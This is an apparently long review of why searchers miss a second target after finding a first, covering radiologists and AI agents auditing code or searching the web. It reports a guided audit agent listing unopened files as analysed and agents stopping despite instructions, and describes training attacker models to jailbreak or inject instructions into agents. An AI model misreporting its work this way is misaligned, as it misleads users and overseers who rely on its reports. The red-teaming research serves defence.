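People sometimes look at a second target without recognising it because the first find has changed what they are looking for. A screener who has just found a pistol may have pistols in mind and overlook a knife. Biggs and colleagues tested this in simulated baggage by varying whether the two items were identical, shared a colour or came from the same category, such as a gun and bullets. People missed the second item more often when it was unlike the first, and least often when the two were identical.

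Fractures show a similar pattern. A first fracture affected detection of a second less when both were minor than when one was major. But another possible explanation is that a major fracture takes up more of the reader's attention.

After finding one lesion in the virtual mammograms, the undergraduates found 36.7% of second lesions of the same type but only 18.9% of those of the other type. The experienced readers found 29.4% and 29.8%. Both groups were still quicker to find a second lesion of the same type. The undergraduates took 5.8 seconds, compared with 10.8 for the other type, and the experienced readers took 3.9, compared with 5.7. Adamo and colleagues suggest that experienced readers switch sooner from looking for one type to looking for the other because they know masses and calcifications can occur together. If they are right, training can stop the bias toward the same type from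 lowering accuracy without removing the bias itself. The study used copies of a single mass and a single calcification, which is a limitation because real lesions of one type vary much more, so the first would be a less exact guide to the second.

Finding one pistol makes people more likely to miss another, and people also miss a second faint letter after finding one that is just as faint. A bias towards similar targets can't explain these misses, so the error must have another cause too. The error is smaller when the targets are similar.

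The bias can also occur without a first finding. Taylor recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than 80% did not notice the gorilla, and most of those had looked directly at it. They had been told what to look for, so an inspector with a narrow brief could miss an unfamiliar problem in the same way, whether or not there was a familiar one to find first.

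### Attention taken up by the first find

The remaining proposal is that recognising and remembering the first target uses mental capacity that the person needs for the second. The clearest evidence comes from timing. People often fail to identify a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, a lapse that psychologists call the attentional blink. The same lapse occurs when people search a still display and their eyes reach the second target within half a second of the first. People with longer attentional blinks also miss more second targets.

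In other experiments, clutter around a target made it harder for people to find only if they had already found another. Movement in the display also made people miss more second targets. They missed fewer when the first target disappeared after they found it, as one would expect if keeping it in mind were part of the problem.

The attentional blink is too short to explain much of what happens in a radiology reading room. In the 1991 chest readings, the average times at which readers found the nodule and the original abnormality were about seven seconds apart. Memory could last that long, but the theory doesn't specify how much capacity a find uses or when that capacity returns. This makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any target that someone looked at and missed could count as support. Adamo and colleagues make the related criticism that the theory offers no mechanism for why a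 target keeps using capacity after someone has found it.

Their own proposal combines the causes. In their theory, the first target becomes the searcher's "attentional template", the mental picture of what to look for. Holding this template in mind takes up memory, which makes every other target harder to notice, and steers the eyes towards similar things. The template fades with time, which would explain why people who search for longer miss less. The theory was largely untested when they proposed it in 2021. The later result with mammograms supports it for undergraduates, but for experienced readers the theory explains only how quickly they made second finds, not how many they made.

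### Faces in the forest

Until recently, the evidence for early termination came mainly from the CT study, the abdominal X-rays and differences between people. Hollingworth and colleagues tested for early termination using images that were as cluttered as X-rays but could be searched without medical training. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. A program compared each face with every possible patch of the photograph, and the researchers put the hard faces where they blended in best and the easy ones where they stood out more. Each photograph came in three matched versions, and each participant saw only one of them.

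Sixty lay people did the experiment online. The researchers told them that each scene could contain no face, one or two, and asked them to find them all. When they spotted a face, they clicked on it, rated their confidence, and said whether it looked happy or angry. They then resumed searching, and clicked on a cross when they thought they had found everything. They had 30 minutes for 60 scenes, with a countdown on the screen between scenes. The researchers later gave 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna a shorter version, with 30 scenes in 15 minutes.

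| | 60 lay people | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Easy face found beside a hard one | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard face found beside an easy one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Total time on scene, hard face alone and missed | 16.9 s | 31.9 s |
| Total time on scene, easy face found and hard one missed | 16.9 s | 21.2 s |
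| Time spent searching, hard face alone and missed | 16.5 s | not recorded |
| Time spent searching, easy face found and hard one missed | 12.8 s | not recorded |

When an easy face was present, detection of the hard faces fell by about 10 points for lay people and 18.5 for radiologists, and both drops remained significant after the correction for selection. Detection of the easy faces hardly changed. There was little sign of the caution seen in the chest studies. If lay people had become more reluctant to click, they should have been more confident about the hard faces they did report, but their average confidence was about the same with and without an easy face.

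Earlier studies may have missed early termination because they counted the time spent reporting the first find as search time. Lay people who found the easy face but missed the hard one spent 16.9 seconds on the scene in total, the same as people who missed a hard face on its own. By the 1991 method, they had not stopped early. But they spent about four of those seconds reporting the easy face. Without that time, their search lasted 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 for people who missed a hard face on its own.

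Hollingworth and colleagues then tested whether the people who stopped soonest also missed the most. They measured how long each lay person kept searching after finding an easy face that was alone in its scene, which ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched for longer found more of the hard faces in scenes with two faces (a correlation of 0.54), but that could be because diligent people do better at everything. A better test is the size of each person's drop, which is how much less often they found hard faces beside an easy one than alone. People who searched for longer had smaller drops, but the correlation was only −0.32, so search time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the drop between people. The true relationship may be stronger, because each person saw so few scenes that chance had a large effect on their measured drop.

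The experiment therefore gives reason to reconsider early termination, a cause that the 2021 review had played down and the template theory did not need. It does not show how much of the drop early termination explains, because nobody made participants keep searching for the full time after an easy find to see whether the drop went away. Some of the misses could still come from a bias towards faces like the first or from attention devoted to it, and Hollingworth and colleagues accept that both may contribute.

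They also suggest several reasons why their task produced early stopping when letter searches mostly had not. Someone looking for a T among Ls can check each letter and know when none are left to check. A forest has no list of items to check, so a searcher never knows whether the search is complete and has to decide when to give up.

Scenes with two faces were also fairly rare. Of the 60 scenes, 12 had both an easy and a hard face, 24 had only an easy face, 12 had only a hard face and 12 had none. After a participant found an easy face, the chance that the scene had another was one in three. Easy faces took only about three seconds to find, so if a participant had found nothing after several seconds, the scene almost certainly had no easy face, and the chance that it had a hard one was about one in two. Participants didn't know these proportions and got no feedback during the main session,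 but anyone who sensed them had a good reason to move on sooner after a find. Moving on early may therefore partly reflect a reasonable guess about where the next face is likely to be, and not only satisfaction with the first find.

Time pressure may have contributed too, though probably more for the radiologists. Lay people averaged 18.6 seconds per scene out of a possible 30, so the limit wasn't forcing them to stop. Radiologists averaged 26.9 seconds, and one overran the limit by four minutes. They spent 31.9 seconds on scenes where they missed a lone hard face, which was more than the limit allowed per scene on average, and they may have made up the time on scenes where they already had something to report. That could be why their drop was larger. But only 18 radiologists took part, fewer than half the number the researchers had calculated they needed, and each saw only six scenes of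 each main type. No group worked without a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much the limit mattered. Radiologists also face deadlines at work, and an agent with a fixed budget is in a similar position.

### What each cause predicts for an agent

If the matched test shows that the agent finds the refund flaw less often when the login flaw is also present, each explanation predicts a different pattern in the shop's audit.

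If finding the login flaw makes the agent stop too soon, it should read less of the remaining code in the version with both flaws. Researchers would have to exclude the steps it spent investigating and reporting the login flaw, just as the forest experiment excluded the time people spent reporting the easy face. Most of the extra misses should come from runs where the agent never opened the refund file. The explanation fails if the agent reads just as much of the other code in both versions, or if the drop in detection is just as large among runs where it did open the file.

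To test for a bias towards similar flaws, researchers could replace the login flaw with one that resembles the refund flaw. For example, the shop's gift-card page might accept the same card twice if two requests arrive at once. If the agent looks for more of what it has already found, it should find the refund flaw more often after the gift-card flaw than after the login flaw. After the login flaw, its keyword searches should shift towards other places where visitors type text. The gift-card and login flaws would have to be equally easy to find, because otherwise a difference in difficulty could affect the result. If the agent misses the refund flaw equally often after either one, a bias towards similar flaws doesn't explain the misses. The agent could also behave like the developers in code review, for whom a similar first flaw helped and a different one did no harm. It would then show a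 bias but no subsequent search miss.

A language model doesn't have a human's attention span, so the third explanation has to be adapted before it can be tested. The nearest equivalent is the context window, which fills up with the agent's work on the login flaw. If that work interferes, the agent should open the refund file as often as before but recognise its flaw less often, and the drop should grow with the amount of work. The explanation fails if the drop is the same whether the agent wrote two pages about the login flaw or two hundred. If recognition drops as much after two hundred pages about a secure login page, the cause is the length of the record and not the finding.

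The chest studies suggest another possibility, that the agent notices the refund flaw but becomes reluctant to report it. If so, its working log should contain doubts about the refund code that are missing from the final report, and its false alarms should fall along with its detections. If either prediction fails, reluctance is not the cause.

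## Whether AI agents end their audits early

When OpenAI announced EVMbench in February 2026, it reported that agents auditing smart contracts sometimes stopped after finding one issue, while agents told to drain a contract's funds did better. An attacker has an explicit goal and can see when the money is gone, but an auditor who has found one flaw has no similar way to tell whether others remain. Momeu and Sen write that an agent works "until it considers its task done", and in an audit the search often ends only because the agent makes that judgement.

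However, OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 40 audits ended early, so "sometimes" could mean two or thirty. It also doesn't say which models stopped, how much of their budget remained, or what they had read by then. The scores don't show how often agents stopped early either. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining funds, and agents did worse at both auditing and patching. But OpenAI attributes the patching results to the difficulty of removing subtle flaws without breaking the contract, so a task can be harder than draining funds for reasons unrelated to stopping early.

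Agents with an explicit goal also sometimes stop early. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) gave five agents 22 contracts that thieves had recently robbed and asked them to repeat the thefts. The agents had up to six hours for each contract, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. One of the most common failures was giving up after several failed transactions. An attacker can tell from the balance when it has succeeded, but not whether further attempts are worthwhile.

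### Several flaws against one

Peng and colleagues also repeated the auditing part of EVMbench with 26 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that runs a model as an agent). Their version had 120 vulnerabilities in 40 repositories, an average of three each. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 of them, or 47.5%. The robbed contracts each had one vulnerability on the answer key. The same agent found 13 of the 20 that could be scored, or 65%.

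Subsequent search misses would produce a result like this, since they make a flaw easier to find when it is alone. But no flaw appears in both sets, so the comparison can't show whether an agent would find the same flaw more often without others around it. The sets also differ in other ways. The 40 repositories come from audit contests, and about 36 of them predate August 2025, so the models may have seen the published answers in training. The thefts happened after the release of every model tested, which should favour the contest repositories. On the other hand, thieves had already found and used every flaw in the robbed contracts, so those flaws may be easier to spot than the average contest finding.

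The sample is also small. With only 20 scored incidents, the 95% interval for the 17.5-point gap runs from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 40 points. Six of the other seven agents tested on both sets scored more than 20 points higher on the incidents, so the incidents were probably easier for most agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools did worse on them, scoring 30.0% compared with 37.5% on the other set. These results don't show that the number of flaws caused the differences.

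Peng and colleagues also counted the repositories in which each agent found at least one vulnerability, which is better evidence of whether agents stop after one issue. Claude Opus 4.6 found its 57 vulnerabilities in 30 repositories, so it did not always stop after its first correct finding. One version of GPT-5.3-Codex found 27 vulnerabilities in 22 repositories, so it found exactly one in at least 17 of them. This could be because it often stopped after one issue. It could also have searched thoroughly, if those repositories had only one vulnerability on the answer key or if the others were too hard for it to find.

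Some of the vulnerabilities were clearly too hard for the agents to find. All 26 agents missed both vulnerabilities in a repository called Sequence. One involved chained signatures, and Claude Opus 4.6 had considered that part of the code and declared it secure, so a longer search of the rest of the repository would not have corrected the mistake.

### How much of a project agents read

Better evidence comes from a study that was not designed to examine stopping. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors*, Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons from past vulnerabilities would help an agent find others. They had Claude Opus 4.6 audit old versions of 19 projects containing 108 known vulnerabilities. Claude audited each version once without guidance and once with two sets of instructions. The first set ranked functions by how likely they were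 to be vulnerable. The second described 13 recurring patterns of vulnerable code and came with a report form based on them.

The guidance helped overall. The agent reported a problem in the right function for 35 of the 108 vulnerabilities with the guidance and 22 without it. Some of those reports described unrelated problems in the same function. Three language models judged which reports were relevant, and their counts averaged 21.3 with the guidance and 15.7 without it.

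With or without guidance, the agent read a median of 12 to 17 files, whatever the size of the project:

| Source files in the project | Known vulnerabilities | Median share of files read | Right function reported, no guidance | Right function reported, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10 | 54% | 8 | 9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 83 | 11% | 14 | 26 |
| Over 5,000 | 15 | 0.1–0.2% | 0 | 0 |

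An agent that reads so little of a large project has ended its audit early only if it still had budget left. Kawakoya and colleagues think the unguided agent ran out of room to read more. The guided agent did not run out, since on the largest projects and files it finished with a median of 134,000 tokens in a 200,000-token context window, leaving about a third free.

The logs for libtiff, an image-file library, show one such ending. The guided agent read 40 files and stopped at its 67th turn, writing "I now have sufficient data to compile the comprehensive report". Its instructions included the line "Never stop until you have found all vulnerabilities". The agent read 67 files over 238 turns when it had the ranking but not the patterns or the form.

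Kawakoya and colleagues attribute the early stop to an implicit sense of completion. The instructions didn't tell the agent to stop when it had filled in the form, and it never filled in all 13 entries (the median was 7.2). They think it stopped once it had covered the patterns that seemed to apply to the code it had in view, and that the form was the main cue. If they are right, the agent would not have thought the form needed a second example of the same pattern from an unread file. That would be close to a subsequent search miss, because the first example of a pattern would have caused the agent to miss the next. But the study shows only that the search ended early, not that a finding ended it, because it never removed the first example to see whether the agent would then find the second.

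The same patterns made the agent more thorough when it had less code to audit. In another experiment, the researchers gave the agent the files that contained the vulnerabilities but didn't say where in the files they were. In the logs they examined, the agent with the patterns reread each file between 5 and 16 times. It reported the right function for 15 of the 21 vulnerabilities in files of more than 5,000 lines, compared with 11 without the patterns. When the agent had to audit whole projects, it reported none of those 21 functions with the patterns and only one without them.

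These failures had other causes besides stopping early. In one file of binutils, a collection of programming tools, the guided agent stopped reading at line 7,999, before the vulnerable function, which began at line 9,287. But the ranking had also left that function off the list of places to look, so the agent had little reason to read on.

How much the form shortened the audits is uncertain. The agent ran only once per version under each condition, so the difference between 40 files and 67 could be partly chance. The explanation is based on logs from three versions of code. The model may also have differed, because the appendix lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent for the experiment with the ranking alone, whereas the guided audits used Opus 4.6. The guided agent also read 12 to 19 fewer files than the unguided agent in every group, according to the appendix, which is hard to reconcile with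 a median of 12 to 17 files for both. But the study does show that an agent can stop when it has room to continue, has left most of the project unread and has been explicitly told not to stop.

### Files that the agent had not opened

In 10 of 47 guided audits, the agent's report listed files as analysed, or as having no findings, when the log contained no sign that the agent had looked at them. The median affected report had four such files. For libtiff, the agent reported analysing all 34 files, including low-priority ones that it had never opened.

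This count was lenient because Kawakoya and colleagues treated a file as inspected if a subagent had read it or a keyword search had displayed some of its contents. On a smaller sample, they also applied a stricter rule that counted only files the main agent had opened. Under this rule, false claims appeared in up to 60% of audits in one group of mid-sized projects, but in none of the six audits of small projects, where the agent could read most of the code.

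The reported vulnerabilities had a sounder basis. In all 47 audits, the agent had opened or at least searched every file in which it reported a vulnerability. It had opened the file for each of the 23 vulnerabilities where at least two of the three judges accepted a finding.

A customer who checks the findings could therefore trust the rest of the report too much. Suppose the shop confirms the login flaw and then sees the refund file listed as "analysed, no findings". The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often failed to mention that a search was incomplete. That omission at least leaves the customer free to ask whether the agent checked the refund code, whereas a false claim that it did leaves them with the wrong answer. Kawakoya and colleagues caught these false claims by comparing the reports with the agent's record of tool calls, which a customer who receives only the report cannot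 do.

### Could the difference be chance?

Agents vary from run to run, so a flaw missing from one report may turn up in the next even if the agent searched just as long both times. In *Re-run inconsistency with BugBot, any update?*, a post on the forum of the coding company Cursor, Alvin describes a trial of the company's automatic code reviewer. The team kept getting new findings when they reran it, and some code changes needed 19 to 30 runs. Someone replying on the product's behalf wrote that the cause was "mostly the nondeterminism", meaning random variation between runs.

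The same reply suggests two other explanations. One is that the first run is meant to report the most significant issues, so a short list may be partly a design choice. The other is that a model asked for ten problems will find ten, then "scrounge up" ten more if asked again. Later runs may therefore contain weaker findings as well as problems the first run missed, although Alvin's developers trusted what the tool reported.

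If agents missed flaws mostly by chance, a flaw that an agent is able to find should appear in some runs and not in others. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* with five configurations of Claude models. Each configuration scanned ten small web applications five times with the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with 44 findings from a conventional scanner made by their employer, Snyk. In 158 cases, a configuration found one of these flaws at least once, and in 134 of those cases it found the flaw in all five runs. If each run had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, that would have happened in only about 5 of the 158 cases.

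In all five runs on the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort missed every path traversal, a type of flaw that can let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The application had only about 380 lines of JavaScript, so its length cannot explain the misses. Tal and colleagues describe the model as finding some representative issues and then failing to list the repeated ones. An agent can do this even after reading all the code, if it treats one example as enough.

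Chance had much more influence on findings that Snyk's scanner had not reported. Of 161 such findings, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. Some were false alarms, but at least one was probably a real flaw that the scanner had missed, and every Claude run reported it. The scoring also makes the results look more consistent than they were, because a finding counted as a match if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place. In larger and harder code, runs may differ more in which real flaws they find, as they did in Momeu and Sen's repeated audits.

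An agent's results can also reflect both chance and early termination. An agent that opens a different 15 of 1,000 files in each run ends its search early every time and produces a different list each time. Kawakoya and colleagues compared the files that their guided and unguided agents had read. Of the files that either agent had read, both had read 85% in small projects and 29% in the largest. With one run of each agent, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in what they read came from the guidance and how much from chance.

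Records of which code an agent opened show whether it missed a vulnerability because it never reached the relevant code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that two general-purpose agents found an average of 60% of the known vulnerabilities in a set of C and C++ projects. Some misses occurred because the agents recognised the relevant functions but did not trace them to the vulnerable places that called them. Random variation in where the agents looked might explain those misses, but random variation in their judgement would not.

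### Agents that search the web

Web research poses the same problem as an audit, because an agent asked to find every item that meets a condition has no signal that its list is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 questions, many of which required a full list of answers. The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, gave exactly the right answer to 66% of the questions.

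Gupta and colleagues found that some agents stopped with items missing, while others found everything and then added wrong answers. The Gemini agent did the latter on about 10% of questions. An agent that always kept searching after its list was complete would therefore risk adding wrong answers.

In one example, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that was supposed to contain all the data for a question about airports, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent came across the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer right. GPT-5 Pro clearly ended its search early, but it did so because of an obstacle rather than a finding. Gupta and colleagues scored only the final answers and had no records of the searches, so they could not count how many incomplete lists came from stopping too soon.

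Low recall alone is weaker evidence that agents stop early. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, and more of what they listed was wrong. These agents may have searched for a long time in the wrong places. An agent can also commit too early to one line of inquiry but keep searching. The method in *DeepRewind* (2026), which detects and repairs such commitments, raised the recall of an agent using GPT-5.4 from 36.5% to 40.3% on one benchmark. The software allowed each agent at most ten rounds, so some searches may have ended because they reached that limit rather than because the model stopped.

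Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Peng, Kawakoya, Tal and their colleagues ran their audits with models from the Claude 4 and GPT-5 generations, or competing models of about the same age. Zhang and colleagues included the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in their experiments with document collections, and their Codex agents still missed many answers because they left documents unread. There is no comparable count of how often the strongest current models end code audits early.

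### What training might contribute

Gupta and colleagues argue that tests with a single correct answer encourage agents to find one needle in a haystack and do little to encourage exhaustive research. Training could have the same effect. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point if its audit report contains at least one real flaw, and subtracts a little for every file it reads. After the first real finding, reading another file can only lower the score, so training would favour agents that stop. If the developer instead gives a point for every real flaw, reading another file pays as long as

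*p* > *c*

where *p* is the expected number of new flaws the agent will find in that file and *c* is the cost of reading it, in points. With *c* = 0.01, the agent should keep reading until it expects less than one new flaw per hundred files.

This shows how early stopping could arise, but none of the audit studies examined how developers had trained the agents. It also can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.6 often found several vulnerabilities in one repository.

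A second possible source is data in which the labels stop at the first error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model at OpenAI to check solutions to mathematics problems one step at a time. They released 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, and they deliberately used labels only up to the first incorrect step. This simplified the comparison with training on final answers alone. It also kept labelling costs low, because a person who has found one mistake already knows that the solution is wrong.

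*ProcessBench* (2024) is a test in which a model must give the number of the earliest wrong step in a solution, or −1 if every step is correct. It ignores later steps because what counts as "correct" becomes unclear after a mistake. If a solution wrongly states that *x* = 3 and then concludes that 2*x* = 6, the second step follows from the first but relies on a false value of *x*.

The practice has continued. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, set the score of every step after the first error to zero. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training label as the position of the first error, and the labels in *LeanPRM* (2026) mark the first unjustified step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalizes the idea by defining *y*(*t*) as 1 if the first *t* steps contain any error and 0 otherwise. Once *y*(*t*) reaches 1 it stays there, so a second error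 doesn't change the labels.

Stopping at the first error is reasonable in mathematics, because each step depends on earlier ones and a single error can spoil the solution. Checking a solution is therefore a verdict task. But the shop's two flaws are independent, so an auditor who finds the login flaw can still judge whether the refund code is sound.

There is some evidence that models trained in this way handle the steps after an error badly. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three publicly available checking models on solutions with correct final answers. Some of the solutions had no errors, while others contained a mistake that the solver later corrected. The models' accuracy in judging whether the solutions were correct was lower for the second group:

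| Checking model | No errors | Error later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The researchers then also labelled the steps after the first error. A step counted as wrong if it built on the mistake, and as correct if it fixed the mistake or began a sound new approach. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a model trained on these labels scored 0.83 at judging individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best older model.

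However, these results are about models wrongly rejecting good work after an error, which is different from overlooking a second error. The five older models in the comparison of individual steps also had different biases, with three accepting too many wrong steps and two rejecting too many correct ones.

These labels are also only indirectly connected to an agent's audits. Developers use them to train specialised models that check mathematics, and Lightman and colleagues did not use theirs to train the model that wrote the solutions. For the labels to make an agent stop early, similar data would have to enter the agent's own training, directly or through a checking model that rewards it, and the habit would have to carry over from mathematics to code. A developer could test this by training two copies of one model, one with labels that end at the first error and one with labels for every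 error, and asking both for a full list of the flaws in the same repositories. If the first copy stopped sooner and left more files unread, the labels would be a cause. No published study appears to have run this test.

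## When the agent keeps looking but only for more of the same

An agent that keeps working after it finds the login flaw can still miss the refund flaw if it looks only for flaws like the first. People have a similar bias. In an agent, the most likely source of this bias is the text in the context window.

### How earlier work steers later work

A language model produces each step by predicting what should follow the text so far. Before the first finding, that text consists of the instructions and some code. Afterwards it also includes the agent's description of the login flaw, the search terms that led to it and the program that proved it. The added text makes some next steps more likely, such as searching for another database command built from user input. Proving the flaw also uses up some of the agent's budget.

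Earlier text affects an agent's later steps because of how these models work, but it takes experiments to measure how much it narrows a search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured something close to this, separately from the effect of having fewer tool calls left. They gave agents questions that required following a chain of short documents. Before an agent started, they filled its record with ten searches along a different chain that led nowhere. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. In a control condition, the record held ten searches of about the same length through unrelated documents. Xiao and Yu counted how often the agent switched, meaning that at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from a useful line of inquiry.

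Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of trials with no earlier record, 87% with the unrelated record and 23.5% with the dead end. The ten earlier searches didn't count toward its 12 calls, so a smaller budget can't explain the drop, and the length of the record explains only 13 points of it. Eight of the nine models tested switched less often after the dead end than after the unrelated record. The difference was more than 60 points for Qwen and between 4 and 17 points for the other seven, including 15 for Claude Opus 5.

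Describing the work in the record as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. This suggests that, in the experiment where researchers hand the agent a first finding from an earlier reviewer, the reviewer's note can substitute for the agent's own work. However, when the agents did the dead-end work themselves, many trials ended before the agent could make an ordinary search, though the agents that got that far generally switched.

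A real finding might steer an agent's search more strongly than a dead end does, because finding a flaw gives the agent a reason to try the same thing again, while repeated failure gives it a reason to try something else. No published study appears to have measured this. Some evidence from code audits suggests the opposite, since Tal and colleagues saw Claude report a few examples of one type of flaw and leave out the rest.

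Steering by a first finding can also help. *When Context Hurts* (2026), a study of teams of agents exploring software designs, found that extra context narrowed the search when agents would otherwise have explored freely, but led them to consider alternatives when they would all have settled on the same default. Similarly, if an agent always begins by checking login pages and database commands, an unusual first finding might lead it to look somewhere it otherwise wouldn't.

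The log could show whether the agent was looking only for more of the same problem. In *Lost in the Maze* (2025), a model reads all of an agent's search queries, along with the correct answer, and judges whether the agent used most of them to pursue the same wrong answer. A researcher could classify the searches in the shop's matched audits the same way.

### Narrow instructions

The wording of a task can make a model leave out a problem even when the problem is in plain view. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, composed 64 short radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule and a second, more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung that is putting pressure on the heart. Four models received each scenario with three different instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up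 of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned the urgent finding:

| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin calls the difference between the open and the narrower conditions the "inattentional gap", after people's failure to notice a gorilla while counting basketball passes. A version with images gave similar results. GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto the lung in chest images when asked to count ribs, but it nearly always did when asked to describe everything.

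Larger models did not reliably do better. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the urgent finding under either narrow instruction, although many of its responses were empty, which left only nine focused scenarios to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the instruction said that mentioning anything else would count as a failure. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are better evidence that such a gap can exist than of its present size.

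Whether the models missed anything is debatable, since under the strict instruction they did as they were told. Shin replies that people miss the gorilla because of an instruction too. But those people were free to mention the gorilla and didn't because they hadn't noticed it, whereas a model may have detected the collapsed lung and left it out. The focused instruction is more worrying because it doesn't forbid anything, and a hospital might well use it. The length of the answer also seems to matter. A single question about the nodule produced the shortest answers and almost no mentions of the urgent finding. With three questions, Haiku's answers mentioned it 88% of the time, though the OpenAI models still left it out.

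None of this is a subsequent search miss, because the nodule was in every scenario and only the instruction changed. The open condition is evidence against such an effect, at least in a short text that spells out both findings, because the models reported the urgent finding almost every time even though the obvious nodule was there too.

The two effects could combine in a long audit, because an agent writes some of its own instructions. If it finds the login flaw and then notes "next, check the remaining input fields", that plan may narrow the rest of the audit just as a narrow prompt would. This is an inference, since Shin's models answered in one step and made no plans. If it is right, a second model with a different instruction should help. Shin gave a second model the original description, the narrow report from GPT-4o mini and an open instruction to flag critical omissions. This model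 caught the urgent finding in all 24 scenarios and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 scenarios that had no urgent finding.

### Red-teaming with one attack that works

In automated red-teaming, the pull towards more of the same can come from training. Developers often train one model to attack another. The attacker writes a batch of attacks, the target responds, a judge decides which attacks succeeded, and training makes those more likely. In a common version of this method, the credit for attack *i* is

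*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of these scores in the batch. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an attack is new. If three of the successes use a familiar strategy and one uses a new strategy, the familiar one collects three times as much positive credit, and a strategy that the attacker never tries collects none. Once all 16 attacks succeed, every score equals the mean, and the batch gives the attacker no reason to change.

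Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in three training runs. The attacker had 14 billion parameters, and the smaller target also learned to resist as training went on. At each checkpoint the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. For each request *b*, Tava averaged the distance *d* between all pairs of attacks and compared the totals before and after training:

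diversity retained = Σ *d*_b(trained) / Σ *d*_b(untrained)

After 24 updates, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. Meanwhile, the usual score, how often their first attempts succeeded against the original target, rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting value, so a short test could have missed the later narrowing. All three runs rewarded only success, and without a comparison group it's unclear how much of the narrowing came from that reward and how much from training in general.

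Researchers have long tried to counter this by also rewarding novelty. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several earlier methods, including curiosity-driven red-teaming, which adds a reward for novelty, and work by Beutel and colleagues, which rewards attacks that differ from past ones. QDRT (2025) trains separate attackers for different strategies. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the ten earlier methods it compares rewards variety in both strategy and wording.

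He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that rewarding varied wording is not enough, because an attacker can earn the reward by rephrasing the same trick. Song and colleagues' measurements help explain why. With one embedding model, pairs of attacks with the same aim had an average similarity of 0.72 when they shared a strategy and 0.65 when they did not, so changing the strategy made little difference to the score. On those figures, an attacker that switched from a different strategy every time to a single one would lose about a fifth of its measured diversity. Tava's attackers lost nearly twice that, so their wording had probably narrowed as well, although Tava used a different embedding model.

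Training a model to resist a narrow set of attacks prepares it poorly for other attacks. A study by He and colleagues compared two attackers trained to hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. One succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and the other in 33%. The researchers then trained one copy of the target to resist each attacker. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the more successful attacker, compared with 27.5% against the other copy. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since thousands of versions of one attack may teach the target to resist only that attack.

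Newer methods reward a change of strategy directly. Song and colleagues give extra credit for strategies that are underused in the rest of the batch, and for wording whose embedding still differs after they remove the part that reflects the attack's aim. Only attacks that work can earn this credit. Against three frontier models, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. The most effective strategies differed between targets. But the method needs a list of known strategies during training, and its strategy reward can't cover any that are missing from the list.

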